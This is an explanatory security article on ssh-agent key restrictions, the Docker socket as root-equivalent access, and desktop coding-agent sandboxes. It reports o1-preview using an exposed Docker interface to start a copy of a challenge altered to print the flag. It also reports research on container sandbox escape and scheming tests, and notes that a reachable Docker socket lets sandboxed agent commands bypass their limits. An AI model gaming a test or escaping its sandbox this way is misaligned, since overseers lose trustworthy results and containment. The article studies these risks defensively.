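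Restricted keys can't sign Git commits, because ssh-agent can check a destination only if the data to be signed includes one, and a commit doesn't. A programmer who signs commits on a remote server needs a second key without restrictions, and anyone who takes over the socket there can sign commits with it too. That key should be one that no server accepts for logins, since an intruder could otherwise also use it to log in. Miller has suggested that ssh-agent could one day allow a forwarded key to sign Git commits and nothing else, though this would require trusting every machine on the route.

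### The flaw that exposed the user's own machine

A flaw made public in July 2023, CVE-2023-38408, meant that forwarding could endanger the laptop running ssh-agent as well as the machines that a key can open. CERT-EU's *RCE Vulnerability in “ssh-agent” of OpenSSH* (2023) credits the discovery to the security company Qualys and dates OpenSSH's fix to 19 July.

The vulnerability came from ssh-agent's support for smartcards and similar devices. To use one, ssh-agent loads a library for it through an interface called PKCS#11. Loading a library normally runs code inside it, and the request to load one could come from a forwarded connection. ssh-agent accepted only libraries in system directories, on the assumption that these were harmless. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38408* explains that they were not necessarily safe to load. An attacker who controlled the remote server could in some circumstances run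 their own code on the laptop, with the rights of the user who had started ssh-agent. Red Hat confirmed that this could happen on versions 6 to 9 of its system.

This gave the attacker the user's files and the ability to act as the user long after the SSH session had ended, but not root on the laptop. The advice to load only keys that open unimportant servers would not have helped, because the attack didn't need a key.

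Since the fix, ssh-agent by default refuses to load such libraries for remote machines. It recognises a remote request by the session binding that the ssh program has sent since version 8.9. FreeBSD's developers quote a warning from OpenSSH's release notes that other tools that forward access to the socket may bypass this restriction. Some tools for dev containers do so because they place the socket in the container without marking the connection as forwarded, and ssh-agent then treats processes in the container as local.

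### Restrictions that silently failed

The design is meant to fail safely, so an ssh-agent that doesn't understand a restriction must reject the key. This protection is lost if the restriction never reaches the agent, which has happened at least twice.

Vulners' *CVE-2023-28531* describes a fault in ssh-add, from version 8.9 until 9.3, that left out the destination limits a user requested when loading a smartcard key. Vulners also lists CVE-2026-39832, a similar fault in a widely used Go SSH library, which dropped the requested restrictions when it added a key to a remote ssh-agent. The simplest test for either fault is to try the key on a host outside its destination limits and see whether ssh-agent refuses.

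The most recent flaw was in ssh-agent itself. A user can lock it with a passphrase to stop it from signing. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026), from 11 August, fixed an error that made a locked ssh-agent refuse session bindings too. If a remote machine opened a connection while ssh-agent was locked, ssh-agent had no record that the connection was remote and treated it as local. The attacker presumably had to wait for the user to unlock ssh-agent, but could then use restricted keys over that connection and load smartcard libraries. In the example with 30 hosts, a key limited to direct logins from the laptop would have become usable from the build server. The flaw affected only users who locked their ssh-agent.

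Red Hat rates the impact of CVE-2026-73281 as limited because an attacker needs both a forwarded ssh-agent and a user who locks it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-73281 openssh* (2026) lists a 21 September fix for version 10 of its system. In August, Debian's *CVE-2026-73281* still listed Debian 12 and 13 as vulnerable.

The other changes of 2026 are smaller. *Release 10.3* (2026) of OpenSSH let users query an ssh-agent for the extensions it supports, and fixed a bug that had stopped some restricted keys with certificates from working. *Release 10.4* (2026) limited the length of account names in restrictions, because very long names could stop ssh-agent from responding. Miller's standard, also from 2026, defines expiry and confirmation but not destination limits, which remain an OpenSSH extension. It recommends that every ssh-agent offer some control over forwarded keys, since otherwise the user has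 only an "all-or-nothing choice" about forwarding.

### The move out of /tmp

Destination limits don't stop a process from reaching the agent socket. To restrict that access, OpenSSH 10.1 moved both local and forwarded sockets from /tmp to .ssh/agent under the user's home directory in October 2025.

The ssh-agent sockets are next to the files where most people keep their private keys, so a sandbox that hides those files will usually hide the sockets too. But if someone mounts their whole .ssh directory in a container to share their SSH settings, the container may now get a working agent socket as well.

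A given machine may not have this change. Debian 12 and 13 ship OpenSSH 9.2 and 10.0, which have the destination limits but still put the socket in /tmp by default. Users can configure newer versions to use /tmp as well. Where the system starts ssh-agent, it may put the socket somewhere else. A Debian mailing list message (2025) shows a configuration that puts it in the user's runtime directory, which holds temporary files for the current session. A sandbox that blocks only the home directory would leave that socket accessible.

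### How many people use the restrictions

No published figures seem to show how many people use destination limits. Bäumer and colleagues point out that researchers can scan the internet for SSH servers but not for clients. They instead collected more than 31 million public keys from GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad. But public keys contain no record of destination limits, which exist only in the memory of the user's ssh-agent.

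Researchers could at least count the servers that support the feature by scanning for them, because a server announces its support for the new login request before anyone logs in. The scan would show how many people could use restricted keys beyond the first server, but not how many do.

The little indirect evidence available suggests that few people use these limits. Users have to request them each time they load a key and keep their host key records up to date. Miller says that people seldom use even expiry and confirmation, which take a single option each. The smartcard fault also went unfixed for about a year after the feature was released, which may mean that hardly anyone had tried the limits with smartcards.

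## The Docker socket and control of the host

Since 2022, users have been able to configure ssh-agent to refuse to sign for the wrong server. The Docker daemon has no comparable limits unless someone adds them. Administrators can filter requests to the daemon, run it without root privileges, or move it to a virtual machine. How much each measure helps depends mostly on whether the caller can still create containers and what those containers can reach.

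### What a caller can request

Programs send requests to the Docker daemon over HTTP. To list containers, a program sends a GET request. To create one, it sends a POST request whose body specifies the image (the packaged files the container starts from), the command to run, the host directories to mount in the container and any exceptions to the normal isolation.

A container's description can include the host's top directory, because the daemon has no rule against it. A process running as root in the container can then change the host's files, because the kernel identifies accounts by number and root is number 0 by default both inside and outside the container. This access is enough to run commands as root on the host, even though the container lacks many of root's other powers.

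The caller can also regain the other powers by starting a "privileged" container. According to Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation*, the manual page for a stricter mode of its desktop product, such a container normally runs with all of root's powers, can use every hardware device and can change settings for the whole kernel. Docker's isolation is therefore a set of defaults that anyone who can reach the socket can override.

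The Docker socket gives control of the host by design, so no update will fix this. Docker compares bind mounts to file sharing in virtual machines, where nothing stops an owner from sharing the host's root file system or even the whole disk.

Programs can also reach a daemon on another machine over TLS or SSH. With TLS, the caller proves its identity with a certificate and a private key. Docker warns that anyone with those keys has root on the daemon's machine, and tells users to "guard these keys as you would a root password". With SSH, the caller uses an account on the remote machine that has permission to open the socket there.

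An SSH key that gives access only to an ordinary account is therefore root-equivalent on a server if that account can use Docker. Disabling root login over SSH, as Matrix.org did after its breach, doesn't prevent this. An intruder who gains root on a Linux laptop through its Docker socket can also open the user's ssh-agent socket and log in to other machines with the user's keys.

### The docker group

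When Docker is first installed on Linux, only root can use it. Other users either run it as root with sudo or join the docker group, whose members can open the socket. Docker explains how to join in its installation guide, and warns that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user". Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, a security audit rule, also states that membership alone is enough to gain these privileges.

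sudo normally asks for a password. Group membership doesn't, and it covers every process in the user's login session, from the web browser to an AI agent running in a terminal. It is also easy to miss in an audit. An administrator who lists the accounts that may use sudo won't find a user whose only route to root is Docker.

Docker's guide offers a compromise for people who work alone on a machine. They stay out of the `docker` group and set a password on it. When they need Docker, they enter the password to open a single shell, and only programs started from that shell can open the socket. An AI agent running elsewhere in the session can't open it.

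This prevents accidents, but Docker says it isn't a security boundary against malicious code running under the same account. Such code can change the shell's settings, or a script the user will later run there, then wait for the user to type the password. An AI agent following an attacker's instructions could do the same, unless a sandbox stops it from writing to those files.

Removing someone from the docker group doesn't revoke their access immediately, because a process keeps its groups until it exits. The person has to log out completely before the change takes effect. A background program started from the Docker shell keeps its access even after the shell closes.

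### Why people mount the socket in containers

Docker doesn't mount its socket in containers by default. ATO Pathways lists a hardening rule that forbids mounting it because doing so "effectively allows for full control of the host". People mount it anyway, usually because a program in a container has to start or watch other containers.

Automated tests are a common reason to mount the socket. Tests for a web shop, for example, may use a real database. Testcontainers, a testing framework, uses the Docker daemon to start one in a container and removes it afterwards. Tests can open the socket directly on the programmer's own machine, but on a build server they often run in a container, so someone mounts the socket into that container. The host's daemon then starts the database in a sibling container, which runs beside the test container, not inside it. If the request includes a directory, its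 path refers to the host's filesystem.

Docker also lists tools that build images in short-lived containers, tools that deploy software automatically, and containers that include the docker command. Monitoring programs use the socket to find running containers. Watchtower, an updater, uses it to replace containers when newer images appear.

The main alternative to mounting the socket is to run a second Docker daemon inside a container, but that normally requires a privileged container, which can also endanger the host. Docker has made mounting easier with an experimental option that gives a new container the socket. In a note preserved in Co-op Cloud's *docker run*, a copy of Docker's command reference, the developer Stephen Day admits to "a few drawbacks" but says the option "resolves a long standing pain point".

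Many of these programs need only a small part of the access the socket gives them. A monitoring program that occasionally reads a list gets the same authority as a tool that builds and deploys everything on the machine.

### Why a read-only mount doesn't help

Making the Docker socket's bind mount read-only does not limit a container to viewing information, according to the blogger amf3. Many people mount the socket this way because they believe it does. amf3 calls this belief a popular myth and says that even large projects such as Traefik, a program that routes web traffic to containers, make the same mistake.

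Mounting the Docker socket read-only doesn't stop a container from connecting to it, because messages sent through the socket go to the daemon and don't change the file system. The read-only option prevents the container from changing files in a mounted directory, and from deleting a mounted socket, renaming it or changing its permissions. amf3 shows that connections still work using a small socket program that doesn't involve Docker, since all Unix-like systems treat sockets this way.

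A monitoring program with a "read-only" socket can therefore still create a privileged container. The label may even do harm if a reviewer takes it to mean the problem is already solved.

### Filtering requests with a proxy

To give a container truly read-only access to the daemon, an administrator has to put a program between them. Ecosyste.ms' *Docker Socket Proxy* describes a popular one from Tecnativa. The proxy runs in its own container with the socket mounted. Other containers send requests to the proxy, which passes on the kinds the administrator has allowed and answers the rest with an error.

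The protection a Docker socket proxy gives the host depends almost entirely on whether it allows callers to create containers. Suppose a server runs an online shop in three containers. The owner adds a fourth, with a dashboard that shows whether the others are working, and connects the dashboard to Docker through a proxy. If an attacker takes over the dashboard, whether they can also take over the host depends almost entirely on whether the proxy lets the dashboard create containers.

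| What the attacker tries through the proxy | Proxy allows only listing | Proxy also allows creation |
|---|---|---|
| List the server's containers | Works | Works |
| Create a container that sees only its own files | Fails | Works |
| Create a container that sees the server's whole file system | Fails | Works |
| Resulting authority | Knows what is running | Root on the server |

With the first proxy, the attacker learns the names of the containers and the images they use. This could help in planning another attack, but it changes nothing on the server. With the second, the attacker has root. In both cases, the dashboard has the same permission to connect to the proxy.

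Tecnativa's proxy has switches that let an administrator allow or block requests by method and by part of the Docker API. It can't allow a harmless container and refuse a dangerous one, because the requests to create them have the same method and address and differ only in their bodies. *Required Docker capabilities*, openserbia's guide to running Watchtower behind this proxy, tells the administrator to turn on POST, which enables creating, starting, killing, removing and renaming containers all at once.

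The guide also advises against turning on the switch for running commands in existing containers unless Watchtower needs it. This is sensible but adds little protection here, because a caller who can create a container also chooses the command that runs in it.

Even the first proxy exposes much more than a list of names if it allows every read request in the containers section of Docker's API. Docker also uses GET requests to return a container's full settings, which often include passwords in environment variables, and to copy files out of a container. Any container that can reach the proxy over the network can use it too, and the proxy's documentation warns against exposing its port to a public network.

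A filtering proxy works well for monitoring tools if the administrator allows only the requests they need. It adds little protection when used with test frameworks, build tools and updaters, because they have to create containers.

### Authorization plugins

A filter has to read the request body to tell harmless containers from dangerous ones. Authorization plugins, which an administrator attaches to the daemon, can do this.

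Docker's *Access authorization plugin* explains that the daemon sends a request to the plugin before acting on it. The plugin receives the method, address, headers and usually the body, along with the caller's name if available, and then allows or denies the request. The daemon checks with the plugin again before returning the result, so a plugin can also block information from being returned. If there are several plugins, all of them must allow the request. Open Policy Agent's *Docker* shows how to write a policy in a general-purpose policy tool to prevent users from running insecure containers.

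A plugin could let the online shop's updater create containers but refuse any that include a directory from outside /srv/shop. If the policy also covered privileged mode and every other exception to isolation, the updater would have roughly the authority its job requires. A policy that bars dangerous options one by one works only if its writer thinks of all of them, which is the weakness Hardy saw in barring the billing file by name. Approving only containers that match a known description is safer, but someone has to update the descriptions whenever the software changes.

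Plugins also receive only part of the traffic. The daemon sends them a message body only if its declared type is text or JSON. When a caller opens an interactive session in a container, the plugin receives the opening request but nothing the caller types afterwards. The caller's name comes from the certificate on an encrypted network connection. A local program that uses the Unix socket has no certificate, so a plugin can't use one to tell a programmer from the programmer's AI agent.

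In March 2026 a flaw in the daemon undermined these checks. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-34040*, a caller could craft a request that reached the plugin without its body, so the plugin might approve something it would otherwise have refused. An earlier fix, for CVE-2024-41110, had been incomplete. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 29.3.1 as the fix, while Docker's advisory rates the likelihood of attacks as low. The flaw affected the more careful plugins, which read the body to check what a new container could access, but not those that judge only the request's method and address.

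### Remapping root

Other remedies limit what root in a container can do and leave the requests alone. User-namespace remapping, for example, maps user IDs in a container to different IDs on the host. In the example in Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, root has user ID 0 in the container, but the host's kernel treats it as 231072, which belongs to no real user. A process that breaks out of the container therefore has no special rights on the host.

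Remapping is useful protection against a hostile program confined to a container, but it does little to stop someone who holds the socket. Some containers, including privileged ones, don't work with remapping, so Docker lets the caller turn it off for a single container. A caller who wants root on the host can request a container without remapping, and the daemon, which still runs as root, will create it.

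Remapping alone therefore leaves access to the socket root-equivalent on the host. An administrator could combine remapping with an authorization plugin that refuses requests to turn it off. Remapping is also off by default, partly because it complicates the use of host directories, whose owners have to match the remapped IDs.

### Rootless mode

Rootless mode removes root privileges from the daemon as well as from the containers, as Docker's *Rootless mode* explains. According to Rootless Containers' *User Namespaces*, a user who appears as root in this arrangement gets no real power over other users' files or processes.

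According to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*, root in a rootless container has the same UID on the host as the user who runs the daemon. A root process that breaks out of the container therefore has access to that user's files, whereas with remapping it would run under a UID that belongs to no real user.

The access a rootless socket adds depends on where the caller runs. A program running directly under the user's account gains almost nothing, because it already has the user's rights. But if the user has confined an AI agent to a container and the socket is mounted there, the agent can escape that confinement, though it does not gain root on the host. It can have the daemon create a second container with the user's home directory mounted, and use that container to reach the user's files and the ssh-agent socket.

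Rootless mode is still the remedy that removes the most authority for the least trouble on a shared Linux server, where one user's mistake would otherwise endanger everyone. On a single-user laptop, the home directory probably matters more than the root account, so the benefit is smaller.

Installing rootless Docker doesn't remove an existing system-wide daemon, and Docker recommends shutting that daemon down and deleting its socket. If the old daemon is still running and the user is still in the docker group, every program in the user's session can still gain root through it.

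### Docker Desktop's virtual machine

Ordinary Docker containers need a Linux kernel, so on Macs and Windows computers Docker Desktop runs the daemon in a Linux virtual machine. Access to the socket therefore gives root in that virtual machine, not on the computer itself.

But programmers want to work on their own files, so Docker Desktop shares directories from the computer with the virtual machine. Docker's *Key features and benefits* gives the example of a user who shares her home directory and mounts it in a container. A caller on the socket can mount that directory too. As in rootless mode, the caller can reach the user's files but not the computer's administrator account. Docker Sandboxes, which give each AI agent a private daemon in a microVM, share much less with the virtual machine.

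Enhanced Container Isolation (ECI) is an optional Docker Desktop feature for companies with a Docker Business subscription. It gives each container its own range of user IDs, so root in a container is an unprivileged user in the virtual machine. Unlike ordinary user ID remapping, ECI ignores callers' requests to turn this off. A privileged container can control only its own resources, and no container can mount the daemon's configuration files.

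ECI also blocks containers from mounting the Docker socket, but it deliberately lets them mount the developer's home directory, because developers would hardly use ECI otherwise. It therefore protects the virtual machine, and the company's settings in it, much better than it protects the developer's files.

### Exceptions to Enhanced Container Isolation

Some tools, such as Testcontainers, need the socket, so administrators can list images whose containers may mount it. Docker Desktop compares each image's digest, a hash of its contents, with the approved one, so renaming an image doesn't get around the list. Administrators can also restrict the commands sent through a mounted socket. Docker recommends a list of forbidden commands, and its example for Testcontainers forbids uploading and building images.

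That example still has to allow container creation. The new containers are subject to ECI, so they don't get root in the virtual machine, but they can presumably still mount the user's home directory. An attacker who takes over an approved test container can therefore probably reach the user's files.

Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation limitations* adds that the same list of commands applies to every approved image, so allowing the updater to create containers also allows the monitoring program to create them. The lists don't yet cover some commands, including those of Docker Compose, which starts several containers together.

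The protection is weaker on Windows computers that use WSL 2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, because the user can enter Docker Desktop's virtual machine directly as root and change the daemon's settings. ECI still restricts containers, but it does not restrict programs that run on Windows under the user's account, such as a desktop AI agent. Docker recommends Hyper-V, another way of running the virtual machine, for companies that need the strongest protection.

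ECI has also had faults. Docker reports that Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignored the command restrictions until an update on 25 September 2025 fixed this. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-6406 (GCVE-0-2026-6406)* (2026) describes a flaw that let a local attacker who could run docker commands escape ECI's restrictions and reach the daemon. The flaw was made public in April 2026 and affected versions from 4.41.0 until 4.59.0, though CIRCL lists no known attacks. An administrator who had approved an image and restricted its commands would have had little reason to notice either fault.

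### An exposed interface without a socket

In August 2025, Docker fixed a more serious flaw in Docker Desktop, CVE-2025-9074. Security researcher Felix Boulet had found that a container could connect to the Docker daemon over Docker Desktop's internal network. The daemon required no authentication (The Hacker News, 2025), so any container could send it commands, even without a mounted socket.

*CVE-2025-9074 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says the flaw let a container control other containers, create new ones and manage images. On some systems, including Windows computers with WSL, the container could also mount the host's drive with the rights of the user running Docker Desktop. Those rights are more limited than an administrator's, but they cover nearly everything a programmer has on the machine. Docker scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of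 10.

Turning off the Docker Desktop setting that exposes the daemon on a local network port made no difference. ECI didn't help either, because it blocks attempts to mount the socket, which this route didn't use. The only remedy was to update to version 4.44.3, released on 20 August. A week later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Docker security advisory (AV25–546)* (2025) noted reports that code demonstrating an attack already existed, but didn't mention any real attacks.

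An auditor who searched this software's container settings for a mounted docker.sock would have found none and wrongly concluded that the containers couldn't reach the daemon. The socket is only one address for the daemon's interface, and anyone who reaches the interface at another address has the same authority. OpenAI's o1-preview model also reached a Docker daemon over a network, during a security test in 2024.

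Docker warns in its security documentation that if administrators expose the interface over a network, containers may be able to reach it even when a firewall blocks other machines. It also warns that without a secured connection, remote non-root users may be able to gain root on the host. Finding out what a container can do therefore requires testing which addresses it can connect to, as well as reading its list of mounts.

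### Podman, containerd and Kubernetes

Most of this applies to other container software, with different default rights.

Podman, a container tool from Red Hat, doesn't need a permanent daemon, and people often run it without root. Red Hat explains that a process in a rootless Podman container acts as the user who started it, whatever account it appears to have, and can open only files that user can open. Podman can also provide a socket that accepts Docker's requests. If Podman runs under an ordinary account, a caller to the socket gets that account's rights, as in rootless Docker. If Podman runs as root, access to its socket is as dangerous as access to the socket of a Docker daemon running as root.

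According to iximiuz Labs, the Docker daemon relies on a second daemon, containerd, and a program called runc, which starts the containers. containerd normally runs as root and has its own socket, which is usually open only to root. If someone mounts that socket in a container, a process there can use it to create other containers with host directories mounted in them. A proxy or plugin that filters requests to the Docker daemon won't catch these, because they go directly to containerd.

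Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines, has a central interface that restricts who may make which requests. A container that can talk directly to the daemon on its own machine bypasses those restrictions. Datadog's *Docker daemon socket is exposed to containers* describes an automatic check for Kubernetes configurations that mount the Docker socket, and warns that mounting it can lead to full control of the host. The host here is one machine in the group, although it may hold passwords or keys for others. Recent versions of Kubernetes usually work with containerd directly, so a check that looks only for Docker's socket may miss a mounted containerd socket.

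## The o1-preview test that exposed a Docker interface

In 2024 o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, found an open Docker interface during a security test and used it to get the answer to an exercise that had failed to start. OpenAI (2024) described the episode on 12 September in the model's system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. No attacker took part, and OpenAI had not meant the model to reach Docker. Unlike the Matrix.org case, the episode raises the question of whether such access can be misused without anyone meaning harm.

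### A challenge that failed to start

OpenAI measured how well its models could break into computers by giving them more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, from high-school to professional level. In these exercises, which come from hacking competitions, contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The models had a standard collection of security tools and 12 attempts at each challenge.

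The model in this episode was a "pre-mitigation" version of o1-preview, which OpenAI kept for research. It lacked the additional safety training that the public version received.

In this challenge, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a program running in a container elsewhere on the network. A bug in OpenAI's test system stopped the container from starting. When the model couldn't connect, it treated this as a network problem and looked for the container. Instead, it found that a configuration mistake had left the Docker daemon's interface open on the evaluation host.

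The model used the interface to identify the broken container and briefly tried to work out why it hadn't started. When that failed, it had the daemon start a new copy of the challenge, altered to output the flag, and never exploited the flaw the challenge was about.

OpenAI calls this reward hacking, where a model finds an easier way to reach its goal when a task is loosely specified or should have been impossible because of bugs. It says stronger reasoning made reward hacking more common in its o1 models than in the older GPT-4o, but gives no rates.

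The model's hacking skills were limited. The final version of o1-preview solved 43% of the high-school challenges, 7.3% of the professional ones and none at the level in between. OpenAI says the pre-mitigation version did about as well, and rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. An open Docker interface takes much less skill to exploit than most software flaws, because the daemon carries out whatever requests it receives.

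Shortcuts were also common in the tests that worked. According to OpenAI, the contest organisers had not foreseen most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found. In one challenge designed around an advanced programming technique, a simple one was enough. That shortcut is of little concern, but the one in the Docker case used the infrastructure that ran the test.

### What the task required and what the interface allowed

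The challenge as designed required a network connection to one program. The open Docker interface offered far more.

| | The challenge as designed | What o1-preview did | What the interface normally allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing containers | Attack a program in one | Listed them and examined the broken one | Inspect, change or delete all of them |
| New containers | None | One altered copy of the challenge | Any number, running any command |
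| Files | The flag | The flag | Every file on the daemon's machine, if the daemon runs as root |

The middle column lists what observers saw, and the right-hand column lists what OpenAI had exposed. If other challenges were running on the same machine, the model could presumably have read their flags too.

Even a contestant with a legitimate reason to repair the challenge would have needed only a small part of this access. The organisers could have provided a program whose only function was to restart one named container in its original form. The model could then have fixed a challenge that had failed to start, but could not have altered the copy.

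The daemon ran in a virtual machine, so root there was not root on the physical computer. OpenAI also says that its test system didn't rely for security on the isolation between containers and their host or on the boundary of the virtual machine, and that the system stayed secure despite the mistake. It didn't say in that account what the system relied on instead, and it moved to microVMs only in 2026. No outsider seems to have checked the claim.

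Still, anyone who tests a model's hacking ability should expect the model to take over the machine it is working on, and should keep nothing valuable on that machine or within its reach. Root on such a machine gives an attacker little, unlike root on Matrix.org's build machine, where developers logged in with keys that also gave access to the production servers.

A secure test can still give a wrong result. A scoring program that checks only for the flag would have counted this attempt as a success, although the model had not shown that it could exploit the vulnerable program. A challenge that never starts can cause the opposite error by making a model look less capable than it is.

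### Resourcefulness or a warning

OpenAI called the behaviour benign, the kind of system administrator's troubleshooting it expects from its models. In the same sentence, it said that the example also reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources or access. In OpenAI's account, when the goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources (access to the Docker host) and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

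Several facts support the first reading. An engineer who finds a service down will look for it on the network, check its container and try to restart it, and the model did these things in roughly that order. Its task was also to break into something, and probing the surroundings is normal in a hacking competition. An interface that accepts requests without a password gives no sign that it is off limits.

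The last step fits this reading less well. An engineer trying to repair the challenge would have started it unchanged and then solved it, but the model started a copy that revealed the answer. Its attempt at repair had failed, so it may have had no working alternative by then. A human contestant could have told the organisers that the challenge was broken. OpenAI's account doesn't mention whether the model had that option or quote the instructions it received.

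Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, took up the second reading within weeks. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he argues that the model "went hard" on the challenge because OpenAI's training reinforced chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, which taught it to notice errors, back up and try another way. He sees no equally simple version of the model that would do this on difficult questions but give up when a piece of software fails to start.

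He draws a comparison with Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn. Stockfish is tenacious because it is good at steering the game towards positions that it wins, not because it has passion or bears a grudge. A version that let you have a pawn or two would be more complicated to build.

This account of where the persistence came from is plausible, but the episode supports it only modestly. According to the same system card, the models sometimes failed to change strategy when their first one didn't work, so their persistence was inconsistent. Yudkowsky also allows that OpenAI could perhaps train a model to work hard without doing anything strange, at least on problems similar to those in its training. He doubts that this would last in a model clever enough to reflect on its own training. One broken exercise can't settle that doubt or his larger argument about superintelligent systems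 that leave humanity no sunlight, because both rest on reasoning about much more capable minds.

The two readings agree on what happened but differ on what the model would do if the unexpected route harmed someone or if its instructions ruled it out. As far as OpenAI's account shows, its test included neither condition.

### The system card of December 2024

On 5 December, in the system card for the full o1 model, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had not observed the reward hacking it had seen with o1-preview on its cybersecurity tasks. In the card, OpenAI doesn't explain the difference or claim to have trained the behaviour out.

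Several other explanations are possible. OpenAI had updated its test methods since September, and if it had also closed the Docker interface or fixed the bug that stopped the challenge from starting, no model could have repeated the episode. The version of o1 in these tests also had safety training, which the model in the Docker episode lacked. It was also somewhat worse at the challenges. Under the new methods it solved 13% of the professional ones, compared with 16% for o1-preview, and OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

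There was also some doubt about which model OpenAI had tested. The card calls it "near-final", but an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that this group of tests had used an earlier version, which followed instructions less well than the released one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Roon in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), objects that a safety document should describe the model people can use. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and got no substantive answer in the two days before he published.

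So the statement is true of the tests OpenAI ran, but it is weak evidence of what the released o1 would have done with an open Docker interface.

### What one attempt can show about intent

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's capability, or what it is able to do, from its propensity, or what it tends to attempt. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts relied on striking anecdotes, and the field collapsed when a researcher began to quantify the evidence.

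The Docker episode is good evidence of capability, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something. Later work confirms this capability. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the University of Oxford and AISI, with 18 tasks and five runs for each pairing of model and task. It reports that large frontier models had high success rates on easy misconfigurations, including an exposed Docker daemon, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later saturated the whole benchmark. But AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says that models escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so", so these results don't measure how often a model would try to escape unasked.

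People still cite the o1-preview episode because the model took this route unasked, but the episode doesn't show how often that happens. With more than a hundred challenges and 12 attempts at each, OpenAI must have recorded over 1,200 attempts by this version of the model, and it described one of them in detail. A rate of one in 1,200 would be misleading, because most attempts presumably had a working challenge and gave the model no reason to look elsewhere. A useful rate would count only the attempts in which the challenge was broken and the Docker interface was within reach. OpenAI hasn't published that number, and it could be one or dozens.

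Summerfield and colleagues also show how such stories lose context when people repeat them. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. Saying that o1 "escaped" similarly omits that a mistake had left the interface open, that the task could not be completed as intended, and that the version tested had not received its full safety training.

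A test of propensity would vary one thing at a time. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, did this with o1-preview for the same system card. It gave the model a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes, and changed only whether a file indicated that the model was already in use or still awaiting approval. The model sometimes behaved differently in the two cases. Summerfield and colleagues criticise many experiments of this kind for pushing models towards the bad behaviour, but a comparison can at least measure the effect of a single change.

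OpenAI could do the same with the broken challenge by running it many times, sometimes with a rule against touching the test system and sometimes with a way to report faults. If the model used the daemon only when no rule forbade it, that would look like troubleshooting, but using it despite the rule or hiding what it had done would be much more worrying. The published account mentions no concealment and no use of the daemon beyond getting the flag. This is some evidence against hostility, but the account is only a few paragraphs long.

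A model with a goal, a route to a Docker daemon and no effective reason to stop can do damage without being hostile. Scott Alexander makes the general point in *The Hugging Face Incident*, about a case in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. He grants to people who had played the incident down that the AI was, in a sense, only doing what it was told, but replies that this is how misalignment, the gap between what an AI pursues and what people want, "was always going to work".

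He is right that obeying a task does not excuse unacceptable means. It is less clear that o1-preview's means were unacceptable, since OpenAI owned every machine involved and called the result benign. Either way, the daemon would have accepted the same requests from an administrator making repairs or from an intruder.

Intent matters more for predicting how far a model will go. OpenAI reported no further use of the daemon after o1-preview got the flag, but the task required nothing more. If the task had required a password stored elsewhere on the host, the same persistence could have led the model to use much more of the daemon's authority.

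## How desktop coding agents treat local sockets

o1-preview reached a Docker daemon that OpenAI had exposed by mistake. On a programmer's own computer nobody has to make a mistake, because Docker is there for the user's programs and an AI agent's commands run under the user's account. OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor can all run those commands in a sandbox that limits which files they change. But a command doesn't need to change a file itself if it can get Docker to do it, so a lot depends on whether the sandbox also blocks local sockets.

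### What the sandboxes restrict

Users soon tire of reading every command a coding tool asks them to approve. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Cursor developers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, says that approving commands automatically makes agents much more powerful but increases the risk of mistakes such as deleting a database. If the operating system limits what commands can do, the tool can run routine ones without asking.

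The coding tool itself runs outside the sandbox. When the AI agent issues a command, the tool runs it in a new process under rules enforced by the operating system, and any process the command starts inherits those rules. On Macs, all four tools can use Seatbelt, which is built into macOS. On Linux, Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap, which limits which files a process can see, and seccomp, which blocks selected system calls, while Gemini CLI relies on containers.

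The usual rules let a command read most of the computer but write only to the project directory and temporary directories. Codex and Cursor block the network by default, and Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy that checks each destination. Gemini CLI's default rules on Macs restrict writing but leave the network open, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

Codex and Cursor use their sandboxes by default, but users have to turn on the sandboxes in Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and the helper programs that connect the agent to other services run with the user's full access.

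### Why the rules don't restrict a daemon

The operating system stops a sandboxed command from changing files outside the project's directory. But if the command can reach the Docker socket, it can have the Docker daemon change those files without breaking the sandbox's rules. The daemon doesn't inherit those rules because it was started by the operating system or Docker Desktop, not by the AI agent's command.

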